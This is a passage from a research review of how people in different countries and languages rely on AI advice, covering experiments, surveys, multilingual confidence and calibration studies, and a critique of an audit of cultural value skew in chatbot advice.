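A newer trial suggests that reliance depends a good deal on how the advice is presented. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1. Its advice contained deliberate errors on three of the cases for both groups. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If these cues can make that much difference within one profession, researchers who compare countries need to present the advice in the same way in each.

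### Moral choices and rescue missions

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarizes the results of an experiment on moral advice with 6,896 people in 12 countries, which is more countries but fewer people than in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. It compared responses to human and AI advisers. Some of the advice was utilitarian, recommending whatever has the best overall consequences, and some was deontological, appealing to duties or rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. People trusted human advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. But they still moved their own judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

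These findings are compatible, since someone who trusts a priest more than a chatbot may well be influenced by both. Wolff's dissertation at the University of Regensburg compared the influence of AI and human advisers directly. In the last of its four studies, participants made a moral decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and decided again. They were much less likely to stand by their decision when the advice opposed it, and the AI and human advisers had similar effects. Participants changed their minds more when they found the advice helpful.

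Nobody can say how many of these people over-relied on the AI, because most moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. The data also don't show whether people changed their minds because they heard a good reason, which is reasonable, or because the AI sounded sure of itself, which may be a mistake.

*From OECD to India* (Agrawal, 2023) compared 302 people in India with 351 in countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Participants commanded simulated missions, either to rescue people or to limit casualties in a military operation. For each decision, they had 30 seconds to choose one of three options, and had to weigh the best average result against the best chance of saving, or not harming, at least one person. Each participant completed one mission with a human expert's advice and one with an AI's.

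The Indian participants had more confidence in the human expert's abilities, while the OECD participants had more confidence in the AI's. But neither group showed much preference for one adviser's recommendations over the other's when choosing. How the two groups differed in following advice depended on the type of mission, which makes it hard to call one population more compliant than the other.

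The experiment has two serious weaknesses as a comparison of cultures. The researchers recruited the Indians through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the others through another platform, Prolific, so any difference between the groups could be due to the platforms. They also didn't record what people would have chosen before seeing the advice, so some who "followed" the expert would have picked that option anyway. The lack of a difference is therefore only weak evidence that Indians and people in OECD countries rely on AI equally, but it does show that a difference in trust can be a poor guide to what people choose.

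### What people say they would do

Surveys can reach far more countries because researchers don't have to build a task. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) used an online survey of 35,018 internet users in 35 countries, about 1,000 in each, from July and August 2023, and analysed the 30,994 people who completed at least half of it. Respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor". The other three were about an AI teacher for their child, a chatbot to talk through a minor mental health problem, and an AI companion to help with daily tasks.

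| Role for the AI | Average share willing | Least willing country | Most willing country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Mental-health adviser | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Egypt was among the most willing countries across the four roles and France among the least. Differences in respondents' gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information accounted for 28 per cent of the variation between countries. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, a gap of nearly 30 percentage points remained between the most and least willing countries.

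Thirty points is a large gap, but people within a country differed far more. The variances that Yankouskaya and colleagues publish imply that nationality accounts for only about 15 per cent of the stable differences between respondents that remain after these adjustments. Men and women, for example, differed by 14.5 points in the case of the doctor, with 49.3 per cent of men and 34.8 per cent of women willing.

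Part of the gap between countries may come from differences in how people answer surveys. Agreement with each of the four statements meant willingness, so a country where respondents tend to agree with survey statements would look keen on every kind of AI. Survey researchers have found that this tendency varies between countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that answers to the four statements were closely correlated, which they attribute to a general readiness to delegate to AI, but a tendency to agree would produce the same pattern. Including a few statements where agreement meant unwillingness, such as "I would refuse to let an AI diagnose me", would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

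The statements also leave out most of the details needed to judge over-reliance. A respondent who would let an AI doctor diagnose them may be imagining an excellent AI doctor, or a free one, and might check its diagnosis with a human physician before taking any medication. The researchers also point out that the word "companion" could suggest anything from a calendar assistant to a substitute for a friend.

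### Trust surveys beside behaviour

Surveys of trust measure behaviour even less directly. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they had heard about AI, whether it concerned or excited them, and whether they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate it. Someone worried about AI's effect on jobs or about deepfakes could still copy a chatbot's answer into an email.

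The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that 66 per cent of respondents intentionally used AI regularly. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reports that 58 per cent regarded AI as untrustworthy. At least 24 per cent of respondents must therefore have used AI regularly while considering it untrustworthy. The proportion who distrusted AI had risen since an earlier survey, which the team carried out before ChatGPT was released.

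National rankings for optimism about AI and for use of it can differ in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents polling in which Thailand is among the countries most optimistic about AI. But Thailand had the lowest rate of use among the countries that InfoQuest picked out from Microsoft's estimates. These two sources support opposite predictions about how heavily Thais use AI advice, and neither measures what Thai users do when the AI gives a wrong answer.

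*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) uses interviews with students and recordings of them thinking aloud to explain why someone might rely on an adviser they trust less. The students considered teaching assistants and instructors more credible than AI, but turned to AI more often because it is always available, nobody else finds out about the question, and there is no risk of looking stupid. Making students trust their instructors even more wouldn't remove any of these reasons.

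In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, however, people with more favourable attitudes to AI were more likely to change their answers on its advice. People with above-average trust also paid more attention to whether the algorithm was described as extensively tested, which made little difference to the others. So an attitude scale can help to predict which people in a sample will follow an AI. National averages are a much less reliable guide to which of two countries follows it more, because availability, cost and the alternatives also differ between countries.

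The question "do you trust AI?" also doesn't specify an alternative. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, asked people in China and the United States how much they trusted AI and other people. In both countries, respondents trusted AI less than they trusted people close to them but more than they trusted people distant from them. The employee in Osaka and the one in Ohio might both prefer a friend's advice on how to refuse the manager to the chatbot's, and the chatbot's to a stranger's. Whether they follow the chatbot could then depend mostly on whether they can reach a friend.

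### Testing the explanations

Familiarity with AI is the only explanation that a multi-country experiment has tested against behaviour. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that it matters within countries, but its effect on national averages is hard to predict because switching rises with familiarity and then falls. They estimate that people would switch answers 19 per cent of the time in a country where nobody had heard of AI, 29 per cent where everyone was moderately familiar with it, and 22 per cent where everyone had the greatest familiarity. The experiment also didn't randomly assign familiarity, and people who read about AI may differ in other ways, such as curiosity. National wealth may not show which countries are more familiar with AI, since people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced economies in the Melbourne and KPMG survey.

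Yankouskaya and colleagues favour cultural tightness, the strength of a society's norms, as one explanation of their results. They suggest that people in tight societies see AI as a continuation of formal, rule-based procedures, and they describe as tight Egypt, Saudi Arabia, India and China, where willingness was high. They did not test this idea, and acknowledge that the survey was not designed to explain differences between countries. Gelfand's 2011 comparison did not include Egypt, Saudi Arabia or Sweden, and Sweden is their example of a loose country with low willingness. For seven other countries whose position they describe, Gelfand's tightness scores and Hofstede's power-distance scores allow a rough check.

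| Country | Adjusted willingness to delegate to AI | Tightness | Power distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | High | 11.0 | 77 |
| China | High | 7.9 | 80 |
| South Korea | Middle | 10.0 | 60 |
| Mexico | Middle | 7.2 | 81 |
| Brazil | Middle | 3.5 | 69 |
| United Kingdom | Low | 6.9 | 35 |
| France | Low | 6.3 | 68 |

Tightness does not match willingness well. South Korea is considerably tighter than China but less willing, and the United Kingdom is nearly as tight as China and about twice as tight as Brazil, yet less willing than either. Power distance matches a little better, since the two most willing countries score high and the United Kingdom scores low. But Mexico has the highest score and only middling willingness, and France scores about the same as Brazil. Seven countries are too few to settle the matter, especially since they are only the ones the researchers happened to mention.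 They do show that the cultural explanation is less obvious than a comparison of only Egypt and France suggests.

It is also unclear how power distance should affect reliance on AI advice. The usual argument is that people who accept hierarchy will follow an AI's advice because they defer to it as they would to a superior. The students' interviews suggest that a chatbot may instead appeal to people because it has no rank, which makes asking it less embarrassing than asking a professor. That embarrassment may be greatest in hierarchical societies, so people there might ask a chatbot more questions without necessarily believing the answers. Surveys of willingness to use AI do not distinguish this kind of use from deference to its advice.

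A more practical explanation is that human experts are scarce in some places. Someone who lives hours from the nearest psychiatrist might accept an AI's help without thinking highly of it. Polling by national income is consistent with this. According to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, every country in an Ipsos poll with a GDP per person below $36,000 expected AI to bring more benefits than drawbacks. Richer countries were mostly more cautious, though Singapore was optimistic. But poorer countries differ from rich ones in many other ways, including several that Hofstede's scales measure, so the correlation with income cannot separate the effect of scarcity from that of culture.

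Of the four AI roles in the 35-country survey, countries differed least about the doctor. The standard deviation between countries was 12.0 points for the doctor, 12.7 for the companion, 13.9 for the teacher and 16.2 for the mental-health adviser. This is some evidence against shortages of professionals being the main reason for national differences, because such shortages should make countries differ a great deal about AI doctors. The large spread for mental health might reflect a shortage of therapists, but it might equally reflect stigma, which makes a private conversation with a machine more appealing in some countries than in others. To test the effect of shortages properly, researchers would need to know what help each respondent could get and at what price.

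People may also turn to AI because they distrust the humans around them, even when they have plenty of people to ask. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes a Spanish-language experiment with 30 factual, emotional and moral scenarios, such as what to do if one wants revenge. Participants chose whether to seek guidance from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The paper links choosing AI to low trust in people. This could explain why Brazilians were more willing than Swedes to delegate to AI. In the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, fewer than one in ten Brazilians but more than six in ten Swedes said that most people can be trusted. It would not explain China, where around six in ten people also said this and willingness to delegate was high. Choosing an adviser in a scenario also doesn't show whether someone would follow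 the advice.

Lasting cultural differences don't easily explain how quickly opinions have changed. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain, according to Stanford HAI. The rise in Germany probably came from people trying the products or the products getting better, since Germans did not become much more collectivist or hierarchical in three years. Culture could still affect where each country started, but a ranking from the summer of 2023 may already be out of date.

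To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure each proposed cause in every participant or, better, vary it. Measuring is fairly easy. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), for instance, participants in a Russian-language experiment on moral dilemmas completed a questionnaire on analytic and holistic thinking before they received any advice. Researchers could measure attitudes to hierarchy the same way in a dozen countries. They could also attribute identical advice to a ministry's official system for some participants and to a student's hobby project for others. If deference to authority is the cause, the official label should have a bigger effect on people who accept hierarchy, whatever country they live in. Offering half of the participants a free consultation with a human expert would test the effect of scarce expertise, and a few hours of training with a chatbot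 would test the effect of familiarity.

None of the multi-country studies described here combines such variations with both correct and incorrect advice. Schultze and Chen's rainfall task was fair to both Chinese and German students, but the researchers did not measure how collectivist each student was, so they could not show why the Chinese students gave advice more weight.

The remaining explanation is language. Horowitz and Kahn's participants looked at pictures, so their English mattered little. In experiments where people write in English with an AI's help, Indian and Japanese participants have accepted more of its suggestions than Americans have. This may be because they defer to the AI or because writing in a second language is difficult. Researchers can randomly assign the language that bilingual participants use in an experiment, which they can't do with attitudes to hierarchy.

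## How the language of an answer changes reliance

Language could affect reliance even if nationality did not. When a chatbot answers the same question in English and in Japanese, one answer may sound more certain or be more likely to be right. The language of a question can also affect the values a model expresses, but most research on certainty uses factual questions, where researchers can count the errors.

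### What "I think" means in five languages

Epistemic markers are phrases that show how sure a speaker is, such as "I think", "it is most likely" and "it is definitely". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) summarizes earlier research on how their use differs between languages. English and French speakers mostly choose moderate expressions, such as "I believe" or "I'm pretty sure". Japanese speakers routinely use weak ones, such as "I think" or "maybe". German and Mandarin speakers use strong ones more often.

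If people routinely add "I think" to statements they are sure of, the phrase is a poor sign of doubt, and it is sensible for listeners to ignore it. Translating a phrase word for word may therefore change how certain it sounds. In ratings that Rathi and colleagues collected from speakers of each language, the Japanese for "I think it is X" was weak, while its French and German equivalents were moderate. "It is probably X" was moderate in French and weak in German.

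The researchers then examined how models use these phrases. They tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in all five languages on 7,494 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Each prompt began with ten worked examples, half with confident comments and half with doubtful ones, to prompt the model to add its own comment. They used three sets of examples, which gave 22,482 attempts per language for each model. Three speakers of each language rated the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 1 and 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate, and 6 and 7 as strong. Classifiers trained on these ratings labelled Llama's phrases. The raters agreed only fairly well, and least in Mandarin.

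GPT-4o broadly followed the habits of human speakers. Among its answers that contained a marker, 59 per cent of those in Japanese used a weak one, while 42 per cent in English, 53 per cent in German and 80 per cent in Mandarin used a strong one. However, it included a marker in 77 per cent of its Japanese attempts but only 29 per cent of its English ones, and the researchers dropped the attempts without one. So although they asked the same questions in every language, the answers they compared do not cover the same questions.

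GPT-4o was wrong in 11 per cent of its confident English answers and 15 per cent of its confident Japanese ones. Its overall accuracy would predict about that gap, since it answered 81.0 per cent of all the questions correctly in English and 77.1 per cent in Japanese. It seems to have made more errors in Japanese without its wording becoming noticeably more overconfident. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 70 per cent of its confident Japanese answers and 69 per cent of its Japanese answers overall, so its confident answers were no more likely to be right than its answers in general.

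### The same person in two languages

To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited three groups of 45 people, who spoke English and French, English and German, or English and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few weak expressions in it. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", in English and 30 in their other language. Each question appeared above the start of an AI's response, for example "It is most likely", but not the answer itself. Participants chose whether to use the AI's response or look up the answer later. In each language, five of the openings were strong, 15 were moderate, five were weak and five had no marker.

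A bilingual participant has the same experience with AI and the same attitudes to authority in both halves of the test, so if that person relies on the AI more in Japanese, nationality cannot be the reason. The researchers also randomized which language came first, so practice and tiredness should not favour either language. The design shows that the change of language matters, but not exactly why, because many bilingual people read one language more easily than the other, and reading Japanese may also bring to mind Japanese expectations about politeness.

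The English–Japanese bilinguals relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English, whether the marker was weak, moderate or strong. The English–German bilinguals relied less on strong markers in German than in English, and the English–French bilinguals treated markers in both languages about equally.

The researchers multiplied how often people relied on confident answers by how often those answers were wrong, and called the product overreliance risk:

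overreliance risk = reliance on confident answers × error rate of confident answers

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on confident answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's error rate when confident | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk for GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| Smaller Llama's error rate when confident | 38.0% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
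| Overreliance risk for the smaller Llama | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

For GPT-4o, the risk in Japanese was 1.57 times the risk in English. The model's error rate was 1.32 times as high in Japanese and people's reliance was 1.19 times as high, so errors contributed more to the difference than reliance did.

Even the contribution from readers is uncertain, because the English figure of 66.3 per cent averages all three bilingual groups. Comparing it with the Japanese figure partly compares different people, which the design was meant to avoid. The English–French group relied on confident answers about as often in English as in French, so presumably about 55 per cent of the time. The other two groups must then have averaged about 72 per cent in English. If both had the same rate in English, the gap between Japanese and English for the same people would be about seven points instead of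 13.

Multiplying error rates by reliance rates also assumes that people are as likely to rely on a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right. This had to be true in the experiment because participants decided whether to rely on an answer before they saw it. Real users can see an answer and reject it if it is absurd. The error rates also came from exam questions, while the reliance rates came from geography trivia that the researchers chose to be hard so that people would need help. People probably catch more errors on subjects they know.

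The product also does not measure over-reliance as Guo and colleagues define it, because GPT-4o's confident Japanese answers were right 85 per cent of the time, so accepting them would often be sensible. Accepting the smaller Llama's answers, which were wrong 70 per cent of the time, is much harder to defend. But the researchers applied the same reliance rates to all three models, and people who actually used such an inaccurate model would probably soon rely on it less.

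### The risk from an average answer

Overreliance risk applies only to confident answers, which were the minority in Japanese. To find how often a confident error would mislead someone per answer, the product has to be multiplied by the share of answers that are confident. Among GPT-4o's answers with a marker, the results are:

English: 42% × 7.5% = 3.1%

Japanese: at most 41% × 11.7% = 4.8%

The 41 per cent is an upper limit because it includes all the moderate Japanese answers as well as the strong ones. If 27 per cent of the Japanese answers were strong, the risk per answer would be the same in both languages, and if fewer were strong, it would be lower in Japanese. Readers of Japanese therefore face about 1.5 times the risk from confident answers, but may not from answers in general.

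Hedged answers mislead people too. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the weak Japanese answers were wrong and people relied on 30 per cent of them. These answers would add 4.4 percentage points to the risk in Japanese, nearly as much as the confident answers could. In English, weak answers would add very little because they made up only about 4 per cent of answers, but moderate ones made up more than half and would add a good deal. Rathi and colleagues argue that more frequent hedging in Japanese gives no extra protection because people readily discount the hedges. Their results make this plausible, but showing it would require the error rate and the reliance rate at every level of certainty in both languages.

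Most everyday answers contain no marker of certainty or doubt, because models rarely include one unless asked. Participants relied on these unmarked answers even more than on confident ones. In ordinary chatbot use, a model's error rate in each language may therefore matter more than how it expresses uncertainty.

### Newer models make fewer errors outside English

Confident errors were more common in older systems, even in English. Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested publicly available models in English and found that, on average, 47 per cent of their confident answers were wrong. The models that Rathi and colleagues used also date from 2024, and the gap between languages has since narrowed a great deal in the strongest systems.

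In their test, GPT-4o's score in Japanese was 95 per cent of its score in English. On a similar multilingual version of MMLU, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.5 per cent of its English score in Japanese, according to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*. In Yoruba, a Nigerian language with far less text online, it reaches 98.5 per cent, though the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches only 87.0 per cent. On an earlier version of the same page, models' Yoruba scores ranged from 52.7 to 80.3 per cent of their English scores. The earlier tests used different translations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

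Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, found similar results with 25 questions from PISA, the international school test, in official translations into 43 languages. At high reasoning effort, which lets a model work through a problem for longer before answering, GPT-5.1 scored 96.8 per cent in both English and Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100 per cent in English and 99.2 per cent in Japanese. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 76.8 per cent in English and 78.4 per cent in Japanese. A user's choice of reasoning setting can affect accuracy much more than the choice between these two languages.

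If a current model made confident errors equally often in English and Japanese, the ratio between the two overreliance risks would fall from 1.57 to 1.19, and the remaining difference would come from readers. At an error rate of 5 per cent in both languages, the risks would be 3.3 per cent in English and 3.9 per cent in Japanese.

These scores may overstate how well the models work in other languages, because multiple-choice questions translated from English are an easy test. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, asked two small open models to write their own answers. The models got 26 to 40 per cent right in English and 12 to 22 per cent in Japanese, depending on the model and the questions. *MultiNRC* (2025) used questions that people wrote in languages other than English. Translating them into English helped models with mathematics but made almost no difference to questions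 about local culture, probably because the models lacked the knowledge in any language. An employee in Osaka who asks how to refuse a manager politely needs this kind of knowledge.

Researchers who use a language model to translate their test questions can make the gap in accuracy between languages look smaller than it is. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same questions in translations by people and by a language model. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored 81.2 per cent with the human translations and 87.1 per cent with the machine translations.

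### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

A higher error rate would be less harmful if models became less confident where they were less accurate. Du and colleagues tested this with open models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of a sentence. Software can accept such an answer automatically when the probability is above a chosen threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the accepted English answers were right, then used it unchanged in 13 other languages. These are some of the results, with changes in percentage points compared with English:

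| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.5% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

On average across the 13 languages, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. In Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Accuracy in Tamil fell by 15.4 points for systems built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, but by 4.0 points for those built on Google's Gemma 4.

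Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, in English and 16 African languages. Given one right and one wrong answer, the models were more confident in the right one 82 per cent of the time in English but only 60 per cent of the time in the African languages (chance would give 50). This may be because the questions were harder for the models in those languages. The gap almost disappeared when Grimbly compared the African results with only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched. It mostly remained when he compared questions that were equally difficult in English, but the models still got fewer of the African versions right, so he could not tell whether the gap came from the language itself or from the questions being harder for the models in that language.

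To keep their error rate as low as in English, the models could have answered only 7.6 per cent of the African-language questions. Asking them to state their confidence did not help. In the African languages, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 56 points on average, compared with 43 points for the probabilities they computed internally. In English, the two measures were about equally accurate.

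Part of the overconfidence may come from the training that teaches models to follow instructions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that this training made models overconfident in languages with little available text, even ones absent from the training examples, without making them more accurate. Models sometimes report less confidence outside English. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read, and their average stated confidence was 0.77 for texts in other languages and 0.81 for English ones, but their confidence stayed high even where they performed badly.

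A model may also express doubt where the user doesn't see it. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, give the example of a word problem in Swahili. A family adopts seven kittens, one of its cats has three times as many, and another has 12, for a total of 40 kittens. In its reasoning before answering, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b went back and forth over what a phrase meant and whether the seven animals were kittens or adult cats. It then tripled the wrong number and answered 55, without expressing any doubt in the final response. Kang and Kim often found this pattern when models had misunderstood a question.

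Kang and Kim think models' main problem in such languages is understanding the question. Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning*, say it is writing the answer. In their tests of 22 languages, having models reason in English closed the gap in how well uncertainty estimates worked, even though the question stayed in its original language. The two teams used different models and questions, so both could be right.

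None of these tests of newer models measured how readers respond. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models. Its lead author, Mark Steyvers, says that developers can train models to give explanations that convey their uncertainty better. The English–Japanese bilinguals relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, so developers cannot simply translate the English phrases that work. They would have to find out which Japanese phrases make people check the answer.

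## Whose values the advice expresses

Language models' answers to value surveys usually resemble those of Americans and Western Europeans more than those of people elsewhere. Many Chinese models show the same skew, though some researchers find that Chinese models lean towards Chinese values. Far fewer researchers have examined the advice models give on questions people actually ask, such as whether to marry the person their parents have chosen. In one audit, researchers compared such advice with survey answers from ten countries and reported a strong individualist skew, but most of their country figures don't match the survey they used.

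### Where a skew could enter

Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) says that English writing about personal problems, such as self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts, is heavily individualist. A model that learned from such writing might tell a user in Lagos to put their own wishes first simply because its training text usually gives that advice.

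Developers then have people compare the model's answers, and train it to give the kind these raters prefer. Raters in individualist societies may find advice to follow one's own judgment more helpful than advice to consult an uncle.

The written principles used in training are another possible source. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to revise their answers to follow a list of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Jeripity Venkata suggests that principles favouring autonomy help to explain why Claude's advice was individualist. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has different principles, scored about the same. Even a widely accepted principle can favour one population. Haslett and colleagues note that developers everywhere train models to avoid harm. On the moral questionnaire they used, Americans rated statements about caring for others highest, while Chinese participants gave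 them average ratings. Training a model to be harmless may therefore make its answers look more American.

A model trained on another model's output can also inherit its skew. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training a model this way. Companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to say which of these causes matters most. To find out, someone would have to train otherwise identical models on different text, or with raters from different countries. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, made a roughly similar comparison between two models that different companies had built from the same French model. Sarvam-m, which an Indian company had adapted for India, gave its best answers in English and Hindi, while the French company's own version did best in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Later training can evidently change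 how well a model answers in a language, but Jain and Chopra scored only the quality of the answers and did not measure the values they expressed.

### What models answer in surveys

In 2023, a team led by the psychologist Mohammad Atari found that the more a population differed culturally from the United States, the less the survey answers from OpenAI's GPT resembled that population's answers. The correlation between cultural distance and similarity of answers was −0.70.

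A year later, Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which converts answers to ten survey questions into two coordinates. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Tao's team attributed this to the training text, according to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026).

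Most of the early evidence came from questions in English, but for *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used the languages in which people in each country had been surveyed to ask GPT-4o-mini whether various acts are justifiable. Its answers changed with the language but still matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, they clustered around the values typical of those countries. On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, the model was stricter than people in most countries, including Western ones, so a Western bias does not explain all the differences between its answers and public opinion.

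### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Because a model's survey answers may not carry over to its advice, Jeripity Venkata asked for advice instead of opinions. In early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each received ten dilemmas that ended "What should I do?" They came from:

- a student who hates the degree their parents chose and borrowed money for
- a newly married woman whose husband expects her to give up her career
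- an employee who is certain that the manager is wrong
- someone whose family has found them a spouse they feel nothing for
- an unhappily married parent whose relatives oppose divorce
- an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home
- someone whose family is ashamed that they might see a therapist
- someone whose big professional event clashes with a religious festival
- a patient who doubts the doctor's treatment
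- someone who discovers that a relative is seriously harming other people

The countries were Brazil, China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Each dilemma had four versions, which separated the effect of the user's language from that of naming a country.

| Version | Language | Country stated | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | No | United States |
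| 2 | Local language | No | The other nine countries |
| 3 | Local language | Yes, as in "I am from India" | The other nine countries |
| 4 | English | Yes | The other nine countries |

The United States contributed 30 answers (ten dilemmas, each answered by three models) and every other country contributed 90, for a total of 840. Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 meaning balanced. The audit used the average of their scores.

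To find out whether the advice suited each country, Jeripity Venkata matched every dilemma with a question from the World Values Survey and converted the country's average answer to the same range of 1 to 5. The result is the anchor, and the gap is

gap = judges' score of the advice − the country's anchor

In the audit's example, career advice to the Indian woman scores 3.9 and India's anchor is 2.08. The gap of +1.82 is supposed to mean that the advice is nearly two points more individualist than Indians are.

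The average gap was +0.76, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, Jeripity Venkata highlights Nigeria at +1.85, India at +0.82 and Japan at −0.43, the only negative figure. Jeripity Venkata attributes Japan's result to the models having absorbed an outdated stereotype of the country as group-minded and hierarchical. Among the dilemmas, the gap was largest for the woman's career (+1.85) and the arranged marriage (about +1.8). It was clearly negative only for the employee who disagrees with the manager (−0.26).

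### What the gaps measure

The example mistakenly uses 2.08, India's average over all five survey questions, as the anchor. In the audit's own list, India's anchor for the question matched with the woman's career is 1.00, so the gap would be +2.90.

A more serious problem is that the audit's descriptions don't match the survey questions. It identifies five questions by their numbers in the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, but only one of those numbers belongs to a question on the stated subject.

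| Subject according to the audit | Number | What the survey asked | Dilemmas matched with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Q71 | Confidence in the government | Degree, manager, doctor |
| Gender roles | Q75 | Confidence in universities | Woman's career |
| Divorce | Q45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives | Job abroad, harmful relative |
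| Religion | Q6 | Importance of religion in one's life | Therapy, religious festival |

The audit seems to have used the wrong question numbers to get its anchors, so the error is more than a harmless misprint. Its "divorce" scores make Americans slightly less individualist than Indians (2.10 against 2.39) and give Japan the maximum of 5.00. These scores are hard to believe for divorce but make sense for respect for authority, since 80.6 per cent of Japanese respondents said that more of it would be a bad thing (World Values Survey, 2023). The largest gap in the audit, for the woman's career, therefore appears to come from comparing advice about a marriage with people's confidence in universities.

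The conversion to a five-point scale also differs from the one the audit describes. By that description, an anchor of 5.00 means a country's average is at the top of the survey's answer scale. For Japan, every respondent would have to have called greater respect for authority a bad thing, but the stated formula gives about 4.6. For American confidence in the government, the answers published by the World Values Survey (2024) give about 3.6, while the audit has 4.10. The anchors seem to have been rescaled so that the lowest-scoring country got 1 and the highest got 5. If so, they show only how countries compare with one another, and subtracting them from a judge's score cannot show whether the advice is too individualist for anyone.

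Even correct anchors might not be on the same scale as the advice scores, because judges score a reply to one person's problem, while the anchors come from a population's answers to general questions. To connect the two, researchers could ask people in each country to advise the same imaginary person, then have the same judges score that advice. They could also use better questions from the same survey, such as whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as paid work, and whether divorce is justifiable.

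The anchors explain most of the striking national results. The Japanese appear more individualist than Americans because Japan's average over all five questions is 4.07 and America's is 3.52. Japan's higher average comes from the questions about respect for authority and religion, and America has the higher anchor on the other three. A society that is secular and wary of authority can still expect an eldest child to look after ageing parents.

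The audit publishes averages that can be used to examine the advice itself. Gaps calculated from these averages differ from the reported gaps by at most about 0.02.

| Country | Average score of advice | Average anchor for the ten dilemmas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
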